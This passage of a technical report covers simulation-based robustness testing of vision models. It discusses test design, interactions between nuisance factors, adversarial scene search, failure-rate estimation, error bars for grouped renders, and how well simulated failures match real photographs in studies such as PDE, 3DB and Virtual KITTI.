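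For rendered weather, the equivalent experiment would test many models on simulated and real fog of similar measured visibility, and compare how much each model's performance drops from clear weather. Hahner and colleagues compared rendered and photographed scenes as training data, which doesn't provide this test. Virtual KITTI renders its copied streets in fog and rain, but the original drives took place in fair weather, so there is no real fog to compare. A simple way to collect real fog images would be to place a fixed camera and a visibility meter beside a road. The camera would record the same street in many densities of fog, with a measured β for each, and a virtual copy could then reproduce the same values.

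## Choosing test scenes and scoring robustness

Even when a simulator can set fog, light, viewpoint and clutter to known values, the tester still has to decide which combinations to render. That choice determines which failures the test can find and what its final score means.

### One factor at a time or every combination

Suppose a test varies five nuisance factors with ten levels each. The smallest design starts from an unaltered scene and varies one factor at a time through its ten levels, holding the other four fixed. This takes 5 × 10 = 50 renders, or 46 if the five series share the render of the unaltered scene. A full grid covers every combination, which takes 10⁵ = 100,000 renders. At PUG's speed of about one second per image, the grid would take about 28 hours for one starting scene.

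The cheap design misses *interactions*, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here are invented detection rates for two factors:

| | Bright light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 95% | 90% |
| Cluttered background | 90% | 40% |

A tester who starts from the bright, plain scene and changes one factor at a time finds that dimness costs 5 points and clutter costs 5 points. Adding the two drops gives a forecast of 85% for a dim, cluttered scene, but the true figure is 40%. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two:

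40 − (90 + 90 − 95) = −45 points

The result also depends on the starting scene. In a cluttered room, the same change of light would have cost 50 points.

*The Power of Light* (2026), a study of training detectors with synthetic images, describes a similar pattern. Detection of a small part called the Cabin fell to 11.3% in weak light against a complex factory background. With the same camera and background, it was 72.5% in medium light and 78.5% in strong light. These three figures alone show only that light matters against that background. The evidence for an interaction is the study's observation that weak light caused no such drop elsewhere.

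### Measuring an interaction

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, looked for interactions systematically. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, meaning a model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. They applied six kinds of change to a simulated robot's tasks, singly and in pairs, with 2,000 trials each. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is a covariance, which simplifies to

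Δ = (s₀₀ s₁₁ − s₁₀ s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²

Δ is zero when s₁₁ = s₁₀ s₀₁ / s₀₀, which means that each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. Fei and colleagues found that Δ was consistently negative, so pairs of changes removed more successes than their separate effects would predict.

In the study's main test, the policy succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary trials, 59.7% with a changed camera and 76.7% with added image noise. Multiplying the fractions of ordinary success that remain under each change predicts 47.2% success with both changes together, while adding the drops predicts 39.3%. A result of 43% would be worse than the first prediction but better than the second, so anyone claiming that two factors interact should specify which prediction the result departs from. The evidence also covers only one policy.

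Testers can look for interactions without rendering the full grid. Five factors form ten pairs, so a 10 × 10 grid for each pair takes 1,000 renders. Testing every combination of a low and a high level of each factor takes only 2⁵ = 32 renders, but misses effects that appear only at intermediate levels.

### Random scenes

The tester can draw a random value for every factor in every scene instead of following a grid. The precision of the average then depends on the number of scenes, not the number of factors. If a model fails on 10% of 1,000 independent scenes, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, whether the test varies five factors or fifty. The average includes the effects of interactions between factors, but finding out which factors caused them takes further analysis.

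The tester also has to choose a distribution, and "uniform" is ambiguous. Madan and colleagues wanted camera positions spread evenly over a sphere. Drawing latitude and longitude evenly would have clustered the positions near the poles, so they drew three coordinates from a bell curve and rescaled them to the right distance, which favours no direction. For the camera's "up" direction, though, they drew a random point in a cube. A cube extends further towards its corners, so this method makes a corner direction about five times as likely as one through the middle of a face. This bias probably did no harm, because their training and test images shared it.

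Random sampling is poor at finding rare failures. If a model fails on one scene in 1,000, a test with 1,000 random scenes has a 37% chance of finding no failures. A perfect score on those scenes rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

### Searching for failures

A search uses the results so far to decide what to render next. Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021), in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, applied this to networks that judge whether two pictures show the same person. Their simulator generated an artificial face and rendered it twice, once from the front and once from another angle. The network made an error if it rated the similarity of the two pictures below a threshold. The search works as follows:

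1. Draw K sets of scene parameters, θ₁ to θ_K, from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean m and a small fixed variance s².
2. Render the pictures and run the network on them.
3. Stop if the network has made an error.
4. Otherwise, compute a loss for each set, which is higher the closer the network came to an error. Subtract a baseline, such as the average loss, to get A_k.
5. Move the mean towards the sets with above-baseline losses, and go back to step 1.

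For this distribution, the standard update in step 5, known as a *policy gradient*, is

m ← m + α · (1/K) Σ A_k (θ_k − m) / s²

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose the search varies only how far the head is turned. If a turn to the right brings the network closer to an error than a turn to the left, the next batch of faces will be turned further to the right on average. The method is called *black-box* optimisation because it uses only the network's outputs and needs no knowledge of how the network or the renderer works. *LychSim* uses the same kind of search to find camera positions from which Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, draws poor outlines. It shows examples of failures but gives no failure rate.

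One network in the face study was right on 99 of 100 random faces, close to its 99.1% accuracy on real photographs. Its reported accuracy under the search was 36%, but this is a different measure. It means that 64 of 100 searches, each with up to 200 iterations, found an error.

A harder version of the test varied 62 parameters: 30 for the shape of the face, 30 for its colouring and two for the direction of the head. For the same type of network, the search found 51 errors in 12,587 iterations, against one error in 1,000 uniformly random draws. Ruiz and colleagues call the search 400% more efficient, but one error is too few to establish the rate for random draws, which could plausibly be as high as 5.6 per 1,000. The search's rate was about 4 per 1,000. Random draws from a wide bell curve, another of their baselines, gave an accuracy of 99.3%, or 7 errors per 1,000. At that rate, 200 random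 draws would find at least one error about 75% of the time, whereas the search succeeded in 51% of its runs. The study therefore shows that search can find errors, but not that it beats every simple form of random sampling.

A separate experiment offers some evidence that simulated faces can reveal real weaknesses. Ruiz and colleagues trained two networks on photographs, leaving out faces turned to one side for the first network and to the other side for the second. On simulated faces, the first network's similarity score was 0.16 lower than a normal network's on the side missing from its training and 0.01 lower on the other side. The second network's scores were 0.18 and 0.10 lower, so it was also weaker on the side it had trained on.

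### Gradients through the renderer

A black-box search has to discover by trial and error which way to move. If the tester has access to the network's internals and a suitable renderer, calculus gives the direction directly. For a loss L, an image x and scene parameters θ, the chain rule is

dL/dθ = (dL/dx) · (dx/dθ)

Standard training software computes dL/dx, which is how the loss changes with each pixel, but ordinary renderers can't provide dx/dθ, which is how each pixel changes with the scene. When a mug moves slightly, most pixels on its edge stay the same and a few switch abruptly from mug to wall, so the rate of change is either zero or undefined. A *differentiable renderer* handles these edges so that the rates of change are usable.

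The alternative is to change each parameter slightly, render again and measure the difference. Alcorn and colleagues tried both methods in their search for poses that fool classifiers. Changing parameters one at a time is practical for the six numbers of a pose, since each step takes seven renders. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) adjusted 2,256 parameters in its stop sign search, including the positions of the camera, the sun and the corner points of the sign's mesh, which is too many to change one at a time. With a differentiable renderer, one backward calculation gives the direction in which to adjust all of them.

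Giving a search more freedom to change a scene makes errors easier to find but less meaningful. If the search can move every corner of a stop sign, it may produce an object that people wouldn't call a stop sign either. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) fooled a classifier by changing only the lighting, then restricted the lighting to natural skies described by three parameters. Errors still existed but were harder to find, and one error under a plausible sky is more useful for testing robustness than several under impossible lighting.

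### From a failure to a failure rate

A search that finds an error proves that the error exists in the simulator. Anyone can render the scene again and check. The search can't establish how often such errors occur, because it deliberately visits unusual scenes and returns to the promising ones. The failure rate is

failure rate = Σ p(θ) · fail(θ)

where p(θ) is how often scene θ occurs in use and fail(θ) is 1 if the model fails on it and 0 otherwise. (For continuous parameters, the sum becomes an integral.) A search supplies some scenes with fail(θ) = 1, but no values of p(θ).

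The share of searches that find an error grows with the number of scenes each search tries, so it can't stand in for the model's failure rate. If a model fails on one random scene in 1,000, 18% of searches that draw 200 random scenes would find an error, as would 63% of those that draw 1,000. A search that finds no errors doesn't prove the model is safe either. In the 62-parameter test, nearly half of the searches found nothing in a network that was known to have failures, usually because the search had got stuck.

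Ruiz and colleagues also tried to map the region around an error. Their program tests the neighbouring points on a grid, keeps those that also fail, and repeats this with their neighbours until it finds the region's edge. With two parameters, it found such a region in only one of four networks, although the search with 62 parameters had found errors in all four. A fine grid over 62 parameters has too many points to test. A more practical approach is to use an error to choose further tests. If a search finds that a detector misses cyclists in front of a low sun, the tester can render ordinary streets with a low sun and count the failures.

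### The mix decides the headline number

As in the penguin example, the weights p(θ) can change a score a great deal even though the model stays the same. Suppose a detector fails on 40% of night scenes and 5% of day scenes. In a test with equal numbers of both, it fails on

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

If only a tenth of the scenes are at night, it fails on

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%

The mix of day and night scenes can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. A second detector that fails on 20% of night scenes and 8% of day scenes has a failure rate of 14% on the even mix, so it looks much better than the first. When a tenth of the scenes are at night, its rate is 9.2%, slightly worse than the first detector's 8.5%. The two rates are equal when about 13% of scenes are at night.

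Testers should publish the failure rate for each condition as well as the average, so that others can apply their own weights. For example, a taxi company and a school bus operator drive at different times, so they need to weight the conditions differently.

Discarding or rebalancing scenes changes the mix too. Fei and colleagues first analysed how various policies performed under their changes, then filtered and balanced the tasks to make a benchmark of 10,030. When the robot's starting position was changed, one version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 30.6% of trials in the initial analysis but 21.7% on the benchmark. They also sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty by how often four existing models succeeded, so the tasks at the highest level may not be as hard for a model that is built differently.

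### What the score should compare

The drop in accuracy defined at the start of this report is a net figure. Suppose a classifier recognises 80 of 100 objects in clear light. In dim light it misses 20 of those 80 but recognises 10 of the others, for a total of 70. Accuracy drops by only 10 points, although the classifier has lost a quarter of its original correct answers. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) therefore scores the share of correct predictions that stay correct after a change. It uses 92 objects under 27 lighting panoramas. A weakness of this score is that each model starts from a different set of correct answers. The study reduces this problem by using objects that its networks recognise easily in an ordinary pose and good light.

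A small drop in score may also mean that the model never used what the tester changed. The robot policy OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, but further tests showed that it was ignoring them. Its success on one set of tasks hardly changed when they deleted the instructions altogether. When they asked for a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often went for the original object.

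Lighting gave a less worrying example. When the lighting changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.8% of trials, while a version without the camera on the robot's wrist succeeded in 68.2%. Fei and colleagues then replaced the main camera's picture with black frames and left the wrist camera on. Three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials, compared with almost none when both cameras were black. The wrist camera seems to explain much of the apparent robustness to light. A tester can check whether any model depends on an input by removing that input completely.

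### Scoring depth models: the PDE benchmark

Procedural Depth Evaluation (PDE), the Infinigen-based test by Nugent and colleagues, evaluates nine models that estimate the distance to every pixel from a single image. Its 38 base scenes each feature a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. Twelve types of change, with up to 60 settings each, produce 13,693 variations. PDE changes one thing at a time, so it can't detect how changes interact.

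Let x₀ be a model's depth estimate for the unaltered scene, and x₁ to x_N its estimates for the altered versions. The correct depths are x̂₀ to x̂_N, and Δ(a, b) is the error of a compared with b. The main version of Δ is the average relative error, so an estimate of 2.2 m for a surface 2 m away counts as 10%. PDE computes three scores:

- *Average error*: μ = (1/(N + 1)) Σ Δ(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ), summed from i = 0 to N.
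- *Accuracy instability*: σ = (1/N) Σ (Δ(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ) − μ)², also from i = 0 to N. This is the variance of the errors.
- *Self-inconsistency*: κ = (1/N) Σ Δ(xᵢ, x₀)², from i = 1 to N. It compares each new estimate with the model's own original one.

Suppose a chair is 2 m away and a model estimates 2.2 m under one lamp and 1.8 m under another. The error is 10% both times, so the instability is zero, but the self-inconsistency is not, because the two estimates differ by 18%. A model whose error is always the same size has zero instability however large that error is, so the instability has to be read together with the average error.

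The average error and the instability are defined for every type of change, because the simulator provides the correct depth even after an object moves. Self-inconsistency makes sense only if the correct depth stays the same, as it does when the light or the materials change. Nugent and colleagues also compute it in two special cases. When the camera rolls, they rotate the estimate back. When they enlarge an object, they move the camera away so that the object covers exactly the same pixels and its depths differ only in scale. They compute self-inconsistency for only five of the nine models, because the other four give depths with an unknown scale and offset, and there is no good way to determine these without using the correct depth.

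The table gives averages over all nine models for some of the changes:

| Change | Average error | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 |
| Object resizing | 1.72 | 0.18 |
| Object translation | 1.75 | 0.26 |
| Object material | 1.77 | 0.31 |
| Occlusion | 1.97 | 0.35 |
| Camera roll | 2.06 | 0.42 |
| Dolly zoom | 1.94 | 0.55 |

Instability was lowest for lighting and resizing, and highest for the dolly zoom, which changes the focal length and moves the camera so that the object stays about the same size in the image. The lighting result is impressive because the changes included strong shadows, but the resizing result is less so because resizing doesn't change the shape of the object's outline.

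DepthPro was the most accurate model, but UniDepthV2 was more stable. DepthPro had an average error of 1.24 and an instability of 0.30, compared with 1.40 and 0.27 for UniDepthV2. The gap in stability was wider under camera roll, where the two models had almost the same error (1.70 and 1.71) but DepthPro's instability was 0.50 and UniDepthV2's was 0.32.

These findings depend on how PDE scores the estimates. Before computing the error, the program stretches and shifts each estimate to best fit the correct depths, so a model is not penalised for placing the whole chair half a metre too far away. The paper's appendix repeats the analysis for five models with stretching only. DepthPro is then the most stable as well as the most accurate (0.87, against 1.05 for UniDepthV2), and replacing all the materials in the scene causes the largest instability. With the original fit but errors in centimetres,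 the dolly zoom has the second-lowest instability of the 11 types of change in the results. DepthPro remains the most accurate under all of these measures, but anyone claiming that a model is the most stable, or that a change is the hardest, needs to name the measure used.

### Why 13,693 renders are not 13,693 observations

PDE reports no error bars, so it is unclear whether 0.27 and 0.30 really differ. The renders aren't independent, because each scene appears in about 360 of them.

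*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a correction for test items that come in groups. Let s_{i,c} be the score of item i in group c, s̄ the overall average and n the number of items. Then

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) )

where SE is the ordinary standard error. The added term is large when items in the same group tend to be above or below average together. Suppose a model gets 80% of 13,693 yes-or-no items right. If the items were independent, the standard error would be 0.34 percentage points. If every item from the same scene had the same result, there would be only 38 observations and the standard error would be 6.5 points. Real results lie somewhere in between.

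Resampling by scene gives an error bar without a formula, and it also works for complicated scores such as PDE's instability:

1. Draw 38 scenes at random from the 38, putting each one back after drawing it. Some scenes will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the renders of each scene drawn, and compute the score from them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

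To compare two models, the tester scores both on the same sampled scenes and records the difference. A scene that is hard for both models affects both scores, so much of its effect cancels out.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) uses 50,000 such paired resamples. For two tasks in which several items share a scene, it resamples whole scenes. In another task, adding coordinate axes to the pictures lowered the models' accuracy by 4.1 points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 5.9. The resampling held the models fixed, so the interval includes uncertainty from the choice of test items but not from the choice of models.

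Resampling can't make up for having very few scenes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard error bars based on the central limit theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and shows that these error bars can also fail when the items are grouped. It favours Bayesian methods that model the groups explicitly. PDE has 38 scenes, about eight per type of object, so it provides very little evidence for a claim that a model is more stable on desks than on chairs.

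The better remedy is to divide the same number of renders among more scenes. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 20 points, and its results within a scene vary with a standard deviation of 35 points. By the formula given earlier for assets, the standard error is 3.3 points for 38 scenes with 360 renders each, 2.0 points for 100 scenes with 137 renders each, and 0.6 points for 1,368 scenes with ten renders each. However, a new scene takes longer to make than a new render. Infinigen took 3.5 hours to make a natural scene, and at that rate one machine would need about 15 days to make 100 scenes and 200 days to make 1,368.

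## Whether the same scenes fail in real photographs

Rendering more scenes makes a result more precise, but only for the simulator. A classifier that misses a rendered hammer lying on its side might still recognize a real hammer in the same position. To find out, the tester can run a paired test, either by building the rendered scene in a real room and photographing it or by rebuilding a real recording in the simulator. Leclerc and colleagues took the first approach with 3DB, their tool for finding weaknesses in vision models.

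### Finding failures with 3DB

3DB, released in 2021 and published in 2022, renders images with Blender. The user supplies 3D objects and surroundings and chooses which properties to vary, such as pose, zoom, lighting, texture or background. A search policy, for example a grid or random sampling, picks the combinations. 3DB renders them, runs the model on each image and records every prediction. The user can then look up the accuracy for one object or for any pair of properties. 3DB can also colour each part of an object's surface by the model's accuracy when that part is visible.

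Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a small classifier with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet photographs. When they coloured a coffee mug in this way, they found that accuracy fell when the inside of the mug was visible. They guessed that the classifier relied on the coffee, because mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain some. To check, they wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The prediction stayed the same across all the liquids from only 20.7% of the viewpoints. The classifier was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Adding water shifted its predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One person went from the guess to this result in less than a day.

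The experiment shows how quickly a simulator can test an explanation, but the 20.7% figure should be interpreted carefully. The more liquids a tester tries, the fewer viewpoints there will be where the classifier's answer stays the same for all of them. The classifier was also bad at recognising this mug to begin with, as its baseline score below shows.

Another experiment placed the mug in 408 photographed surroundings. Accuracy was highest in front of skies, fields and mountains, and lowest indoors and in cities, where mugs are usually found. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that busy backgrounds interfere with classification, and accuracy tended to fall as the number of edges in the background rose.

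### Photographing the renders

For the physical test, Leclerc and colleagues modelled a studio room, copying its geometry and materials from reference pictures and its lighting from a panorama. They took objects from a standard collection of household items with existing 3D models and from Amazon, and scanned the Amazon ones. Scanning records reflections as part of an object's colour and can't measure how metallic a surface is, so they adjusted the textures by hand.

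They then rendered each object in realistic positions and orientations, and picked five renders that ResNet-18 got right and five that it got wrong. To recreate a render, they put the object roughly in place and opened a phone app that laid a transparent copy of the render over the camera's view. They adjusted the object until the two lined up, then took the photograph with a handheld iPhone.

The classifier was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Agreement was higher for objects with simple, non-metallic materials, such as the bowl, the mug and a sandal, than for the metallic hammer and drill. Scans capture metal worst, so the materials are a plausible cause, though the researchers say confirming this would take a larger study.

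Since half of the chosen renders were failures, a simulator with no relation to reality would agree with the photographs 50% of the time, however good the classifier was on photographs. The 85% agreement between render and photograph is well above that. It may understate how good the renders are, because some mismatches could come from small errors in placing the object or the camera. Madan and colleagues found that tiny camera movements can make a ResNet-18 fail, and nobody can place a drill by hand to the exact millimetre. A tester could measure this effect by removing the object, putting it back and photographing it again. If the classifier's results on the two photographs matched only 90% of the time, 85% would be close to the best possible agreement between render and photograph.

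However, the test covers only one classifier, a 2015 design, in one room whose lighting and materials the researchers had carefully copied. With ten scenes per object, a single photograph changes an object's agreement rate by 10 percentage points. Even if all five of an object's failures carry over to the photographs, the evidence is weak, because a true carry-over rate of 55% would produce the same result about 5% of the time.

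The physical scenes also varied only the position and orientation of the objects. The 85% figure therefore doesn't cover the findings about backgrounds or about the liquid in the mug, although the finding about liquid would be easy to check by photographing a real mug with milk in it.

### From agreement to a failure rate

Choosing equal numbers of successes and failures makes the test efficient, but it means that the photographs can't show how often the classifier fails in the room. The result also can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how the 15% of mismatches divide between simulated successes and simulated failures. Let q be the share of simulated scenes that fail, c_f the share of those failures that also fail in reality, and c_s the share of simulated successes that also succeed in reality. Then

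real failure rate = q · c_f + (1 − q)(1 − c_s)

Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 simulated scenes, and that 85% of the failures and 85% of the successes recur in real photographs. The model then fails on real photographs of 85 of the 100 scenes it failed in simulation, and 135 of the 900 it passed. Its real failure rate is 220 in 1,000, or 22%, more than double the simulated 10%. Most of the real failures come from scenes the model passed in simulation, because there are nine times as many of them.

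When a test has equal numbers of simulated successes and failures, as this one did, the overall agreement is the average of c_s and c_f. Different pairs of values can therefore give the same 85%:

| Successes that carry over | Failures that carry over | Real failure rate if 10% fail in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 7% |
| 85% | 85% | 22% |
| 70% | 100% | 37% |

The rarer the simulated failures are, the more the real failure rate depends on c_s, the share of simulated successes that also succeed in photographs. If only 1% of simulated scenes fail and both rates are 85%, the real failure rate is 15.7%. Leclerc and colleagues rightly report the two rates separately for each object. Those rates apply to all simulated scenes only if the photographed scenes are typical of the simulated successes and failures they came from.

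With 85% agreement, an engineer looking for failures to investigate can expect most of the simulated ones to be real. But the engineer can't use the simulated failure rate without correction to show that a model fails in less than 10% of scenes.

### Objects that fail in easy poses

Before looking for failures, Leclerc and colleagues checked that ResNet-18 could recognise their 3D objects in easy poses on a white background. They compared the results with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same categories. Here are eight of the 16 categories:

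| Category | Simulated object | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 100.0% | 66.0% |
| Lemon | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| Banana | 96.8% | 82.0% |
| Golf ball | 95.0% | 82.0% |
| Hammer | 65.6% | 54.0% |
| Drill | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Bowl | 17.5% | 84.0% |
| Mug | 13.4% | 42.0% |

The averages of the two columns are about 3 points apart (69.0% and 65.8%), but the scores for individual categories differ by 27 points on average. Anyone who compared only the averages would think the simulator matched the photographs well.

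The paper describes these simulated scores as reasonable, which is hard to accept for the bowl and the mug. Yet these two objects were among those whose renders agreed best with the photographs in the physical test. If the researchers used the same 3D models in both tests, ResNet-18 probably recognises this particular bowl poorly both in the simulator and in reality. A low baseline score therefore doesn't prove that the rendering is bad.

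### Cloning a recorded drive

Recreating renders by hand is impractical for a street full of traffic, so researchers in autonomous driving usually start from a real recording. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) created Virtual KITTI by cloning five videos from KITTI, a collection recorded from a car in Karlsruhe, Germany, mostly in sunshine. A program used KITTI's data on the camera's path and the position and size of each labelled car to place virtual cars and the main roads in a game engine. The researchers added buildings, trees and side roads by hand, and adjusted the sun until the brightness and shadows looked right. Each world took about one working day.

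Two programs that follow cars through a video, using a detector trained on real images, were tested on real videos and on simulated clones of those videos. The main score, *MOTA*, starts at 100% and falls with every missed car, false alarm and confusion of one car with another. One program averaged 81.7% on the real videos and 82.2% on the clones, and the other averaged 85.9% and 86.0%.

The method partly guarantees this nearly perfect agreement between scores. For each pair of videos, an automatic search chose tracker settings that gave high scores on both videos and a small difference between the two scores. The result shows that some settings make the two scores match. A stricter test would first choose the settings using other videos, as a developer has to do before a car goes on the road.

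A tracker can also make different errors in the real and cloned videos yet get the same score. On a video from a busy junction, one of the trackers scored 88.3% in both versions. In the real video, it missed 9.4% of the cars, and 1.2% of its detections were false alarms. In the clone, the figures were 4.6% and 5.4%. The scores matched because the extra misses in the real video offset the extra false alarms in the clone.

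The pairing matches the movements of the camera and the labelled cars, but not the exact car models, the buildings or the trees. The labels also differ, because people drew the boxes around the real cars while the simulator computed its boxes by a fixed rule. The hand-drawn boxes were usually slightly too large, and half-hidden cars were treated inconsistently. Gaidon and colleagues attribute most of the remaining differences in the scores to the labelling. For one tracker, the share of cars tracked for at least 80% of the time was 73.9% in the real videos and 63.9% in the clones.

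### A clear-weather match does not validate the rain

Gaidon and colleagues then changed the weather in the clones. Fog lowered the two trackers' scores by 45.2 and 57.4 points, and rain lowered them by 7.8 and 12.0. They argue that a small gap between the original videos and the clones makes it possible to measure such effects. But they measured that gap in clear weather, without the simulated rain, which consisted of simple falling particles with no drops on the lens.

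A later version of the dataset gives an unintended check on this argument. Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020), in *Virtual KITTI 2*, rendered the same five worlds again with newer graphics, leaving the geometry and all the movements unchanged. Using a newer detector, they compared both versions with the real videos. The older clones scored 90.1% and the real videos 90.1%. The newer clones scored 91.2% and the real videos 91.5%. By this measure, both versions pass. The effects of the changed conditions are much less alike:

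| Change | Points lost, older graphics | Points lost, newer graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Camera turned 15° to the right | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Camera turned 30° to the right | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Morning light | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Overcast sky | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Rain | 29.8 | 16.5 |
| Fog | 72.8 | 79.6 |

Fog and rain are the worst conditions in both versions. But with the older graphics, morning light lowers performance twice as much as turning the camera by 30 degrees, while with the newer graphics it lowers performance less than turning the camera does. A developer deciding whether to work on lighting or viewpoint would reach opposite conclusions from two simulators that match the same real videos in clear weather.

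Cabon and colleagues say that the two versions implement the conditions too differently for an easy comparison. The tracker's settings also came from a separate search for each version, which could explain some of the differences. Both sets of results could be correct if one version shows a downpour and the other lighter rain. The match in clear weather doesn't establish which real rain, if any, would lower the tracker's score by 16.5 or 29.8 points. Finding out would require a recording of a real street in rain.

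How closely the clones match real video in clear weather depends on the task and the scene. Cabon and colleagues also ran a network that estimates depth from a single image. In one of the five worlds, its average relative error was 18.7% on the real video and about 20% on both clones. In another, it was 10.8% on the real video, 15.7% on the older clone and 22.6% on the newer one, so the clone with better graphics was the worse match. An overcast sky reduced the error on that newer clone to 16.9%. Simulator results alone could therefore suggest that clouds help the network, even though its error on the clear clone was already about twice its error on the real video.

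### Making a synthetic partner from the labels

Researchers can also pair real and synthetic images without building a 3D copy of the street. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues, 2021) starts from a real street photograph and its label map, which marks every pixel as road, car, person and so on. A neural network called vid2vid generates a realistic picture from the label map. The photograph and the generated picture have the same correct label at every pixel, so the researchers can run a segmentation model on both and compare its errors.

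If the errors are similar enough, the tester takes label maps from the CARLA driving simulator and uses vid2vid to render them in the same style, so the model is never shown CARLA's own graphics. The method assumes that CARLA's label maps resemble real ones more closely than its pictures resemble photographs, which is plausible because a label map contains only outlines.

The experiment used 500 labelled photographs from Cityscapes and another 15,000 labelled by a different network. For cars and for people, the model's scores on the real and synthetic images correlated at 0.7, which Rosenzweig and colleagues call surprisingly strong. For the average score per image, the correlation was 0.40 on the smaller set and 0.46 on the larger one, so the synthetic score accounts for only 16% to 21% of the variation in the real one. We would also expect some agreement because the real and synthetic images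 share a layout, and a tiny, distant car is hard to outline in any picture.

Besides comparing scores, the researchers counted how often the model confused particular categories, such as labelling pavement as road or building. On the larger set, these confusions were fairly similar in real and synthetic images for categories that cover many pixels, but the errors did not always carry over. They also trained a simple set of rules to predict, from the model's output alone, whether its input was real or synthetic. The rules were usually right, and on average more accurate when applied only to the model's errors. The model therefore made recognisably different mistakes on the two kinds of image, even in categories where its scores were similar.

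This design matches the layout exactly but not the appearance. A label map doesn't record the colour of a car, the direction of the sun or the density of fog, so vid2vid has to generate them. The method can test whether a model copes with a child stepping out between parked cars, but not whether it copes with the same scene at dusk. The validation may also be too favourable, because vid2vid and the tested model were both trained on Cityscapes.

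### Digital twins of city districts

Recent work has made the copied surroundings more accurate. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, use a *digital twin*, or virtual copy, of two urban districts in South Korea that already contains the real road network and buildings. For each recorded drive, their software finds the matching route in the twin and replaces every vehicle with the library model closest in size and appearance. It then estimates where the sensors sat on the car. A diffusion model trained on pairs of renders and photographs can make the rendered images look more realistic.

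They ran three detectors trained on real images from these districts on the real validation frames, the renders and the repainted renders. The scores are mean average precision:

| Detector | Real images | Renders | Repainted renders |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors scored only about half as high on the renders as on real data, a much larger gap than Virtual KITTI's. This is partly because nobody tuned the detectors to close the gap. The task is also harder, since the detectors have to locate each vehicle in three dimensions.

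Repainting made the images far more realistic by the usual statistical measure, FID, which fell from 101.3 to 12.7 (lower is better). But the detectors still scored 31% to 41% lower on them than on real photographs.

Some of this loss comes from the position of the virtual vehicles rather than their appearance. Their corners were on average 0.565 m away from those of the real vehicles, and Lim and colleagues scored every detection against the real positions. A detector could lose points even if it located a virtual car perfectly. Scoring the same detections against the virtual positions as well would separate the two causes.

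The study pairs real recordings with a simulated twin but reports average scores, so it doesn't show whether a detector misses the same vehicles in both. The detectors date from 2021 and 2022, so the results may not hold for newer models. The recordings show daytime city driving, so the twin's night and weather conditions have no real counterpart here either.

### Objects without a partner

A paired test can also give too favorable a result if it skips objects that have no match in the other image. *Instance Performance Difference* compares photographs of artificial lunar terrain with renders of the same terrain. A program matches each rock in the photograph to the same rock in the render. It then scores how well the detector's box fits the rock in each picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the differences between the paired scores.

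For a detector trained on real photographs, the average difference was 0.23 with a general-purpose model of how surfaces reflect light and 0.32 with the Hapke model, which planetary scientists developed for surfaces like the Moon's. The Hapke model therefore gave the worse match, at least with the settings used here.

Some rocks were visible in the renders but hidden in the shadow of a wall in the photographs. They had no labelled match, so they were left out of the average. But testers need to know about these rocks, because the simulation shows them where a rover's real camera would not.

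The opposite problem occurs when the real scene contains things that the simulator lacks. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) compared a digital twin with real roadside recordings. It used lidar, but the same gap could affect cameras. The twin's cars were 15% shorter than the real ones, which a tester can find by measuring them, but the missing street clutter was harder to notice. On one set of real recordings, a detector trained in the twin reported many pedestrians with high confidence, and two thirds of these detections were on clutter that the twin didn't contain. A test that compares only the labelled cars and people in both worlds would miss these false alarms. Testers should also count the objects that appear in only one world, and report the detector's false alarms separately for each.

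## Whether simulated tests rank vision models correctly

A simulated test can still identify the best of several detectors despite some of these mismatches, provided they lower every detector's score by a similar amount. Scores from the South Korean digital twin suggest that they don't always do so. PETR beat DETR3D by 7.0 points on real images but by only 0.3 on the plain renders. On the repainted renders, which are more realistic, DETR3D led by 1.5 points, so a team relying on them would have picked the detector that performed worse on real images.

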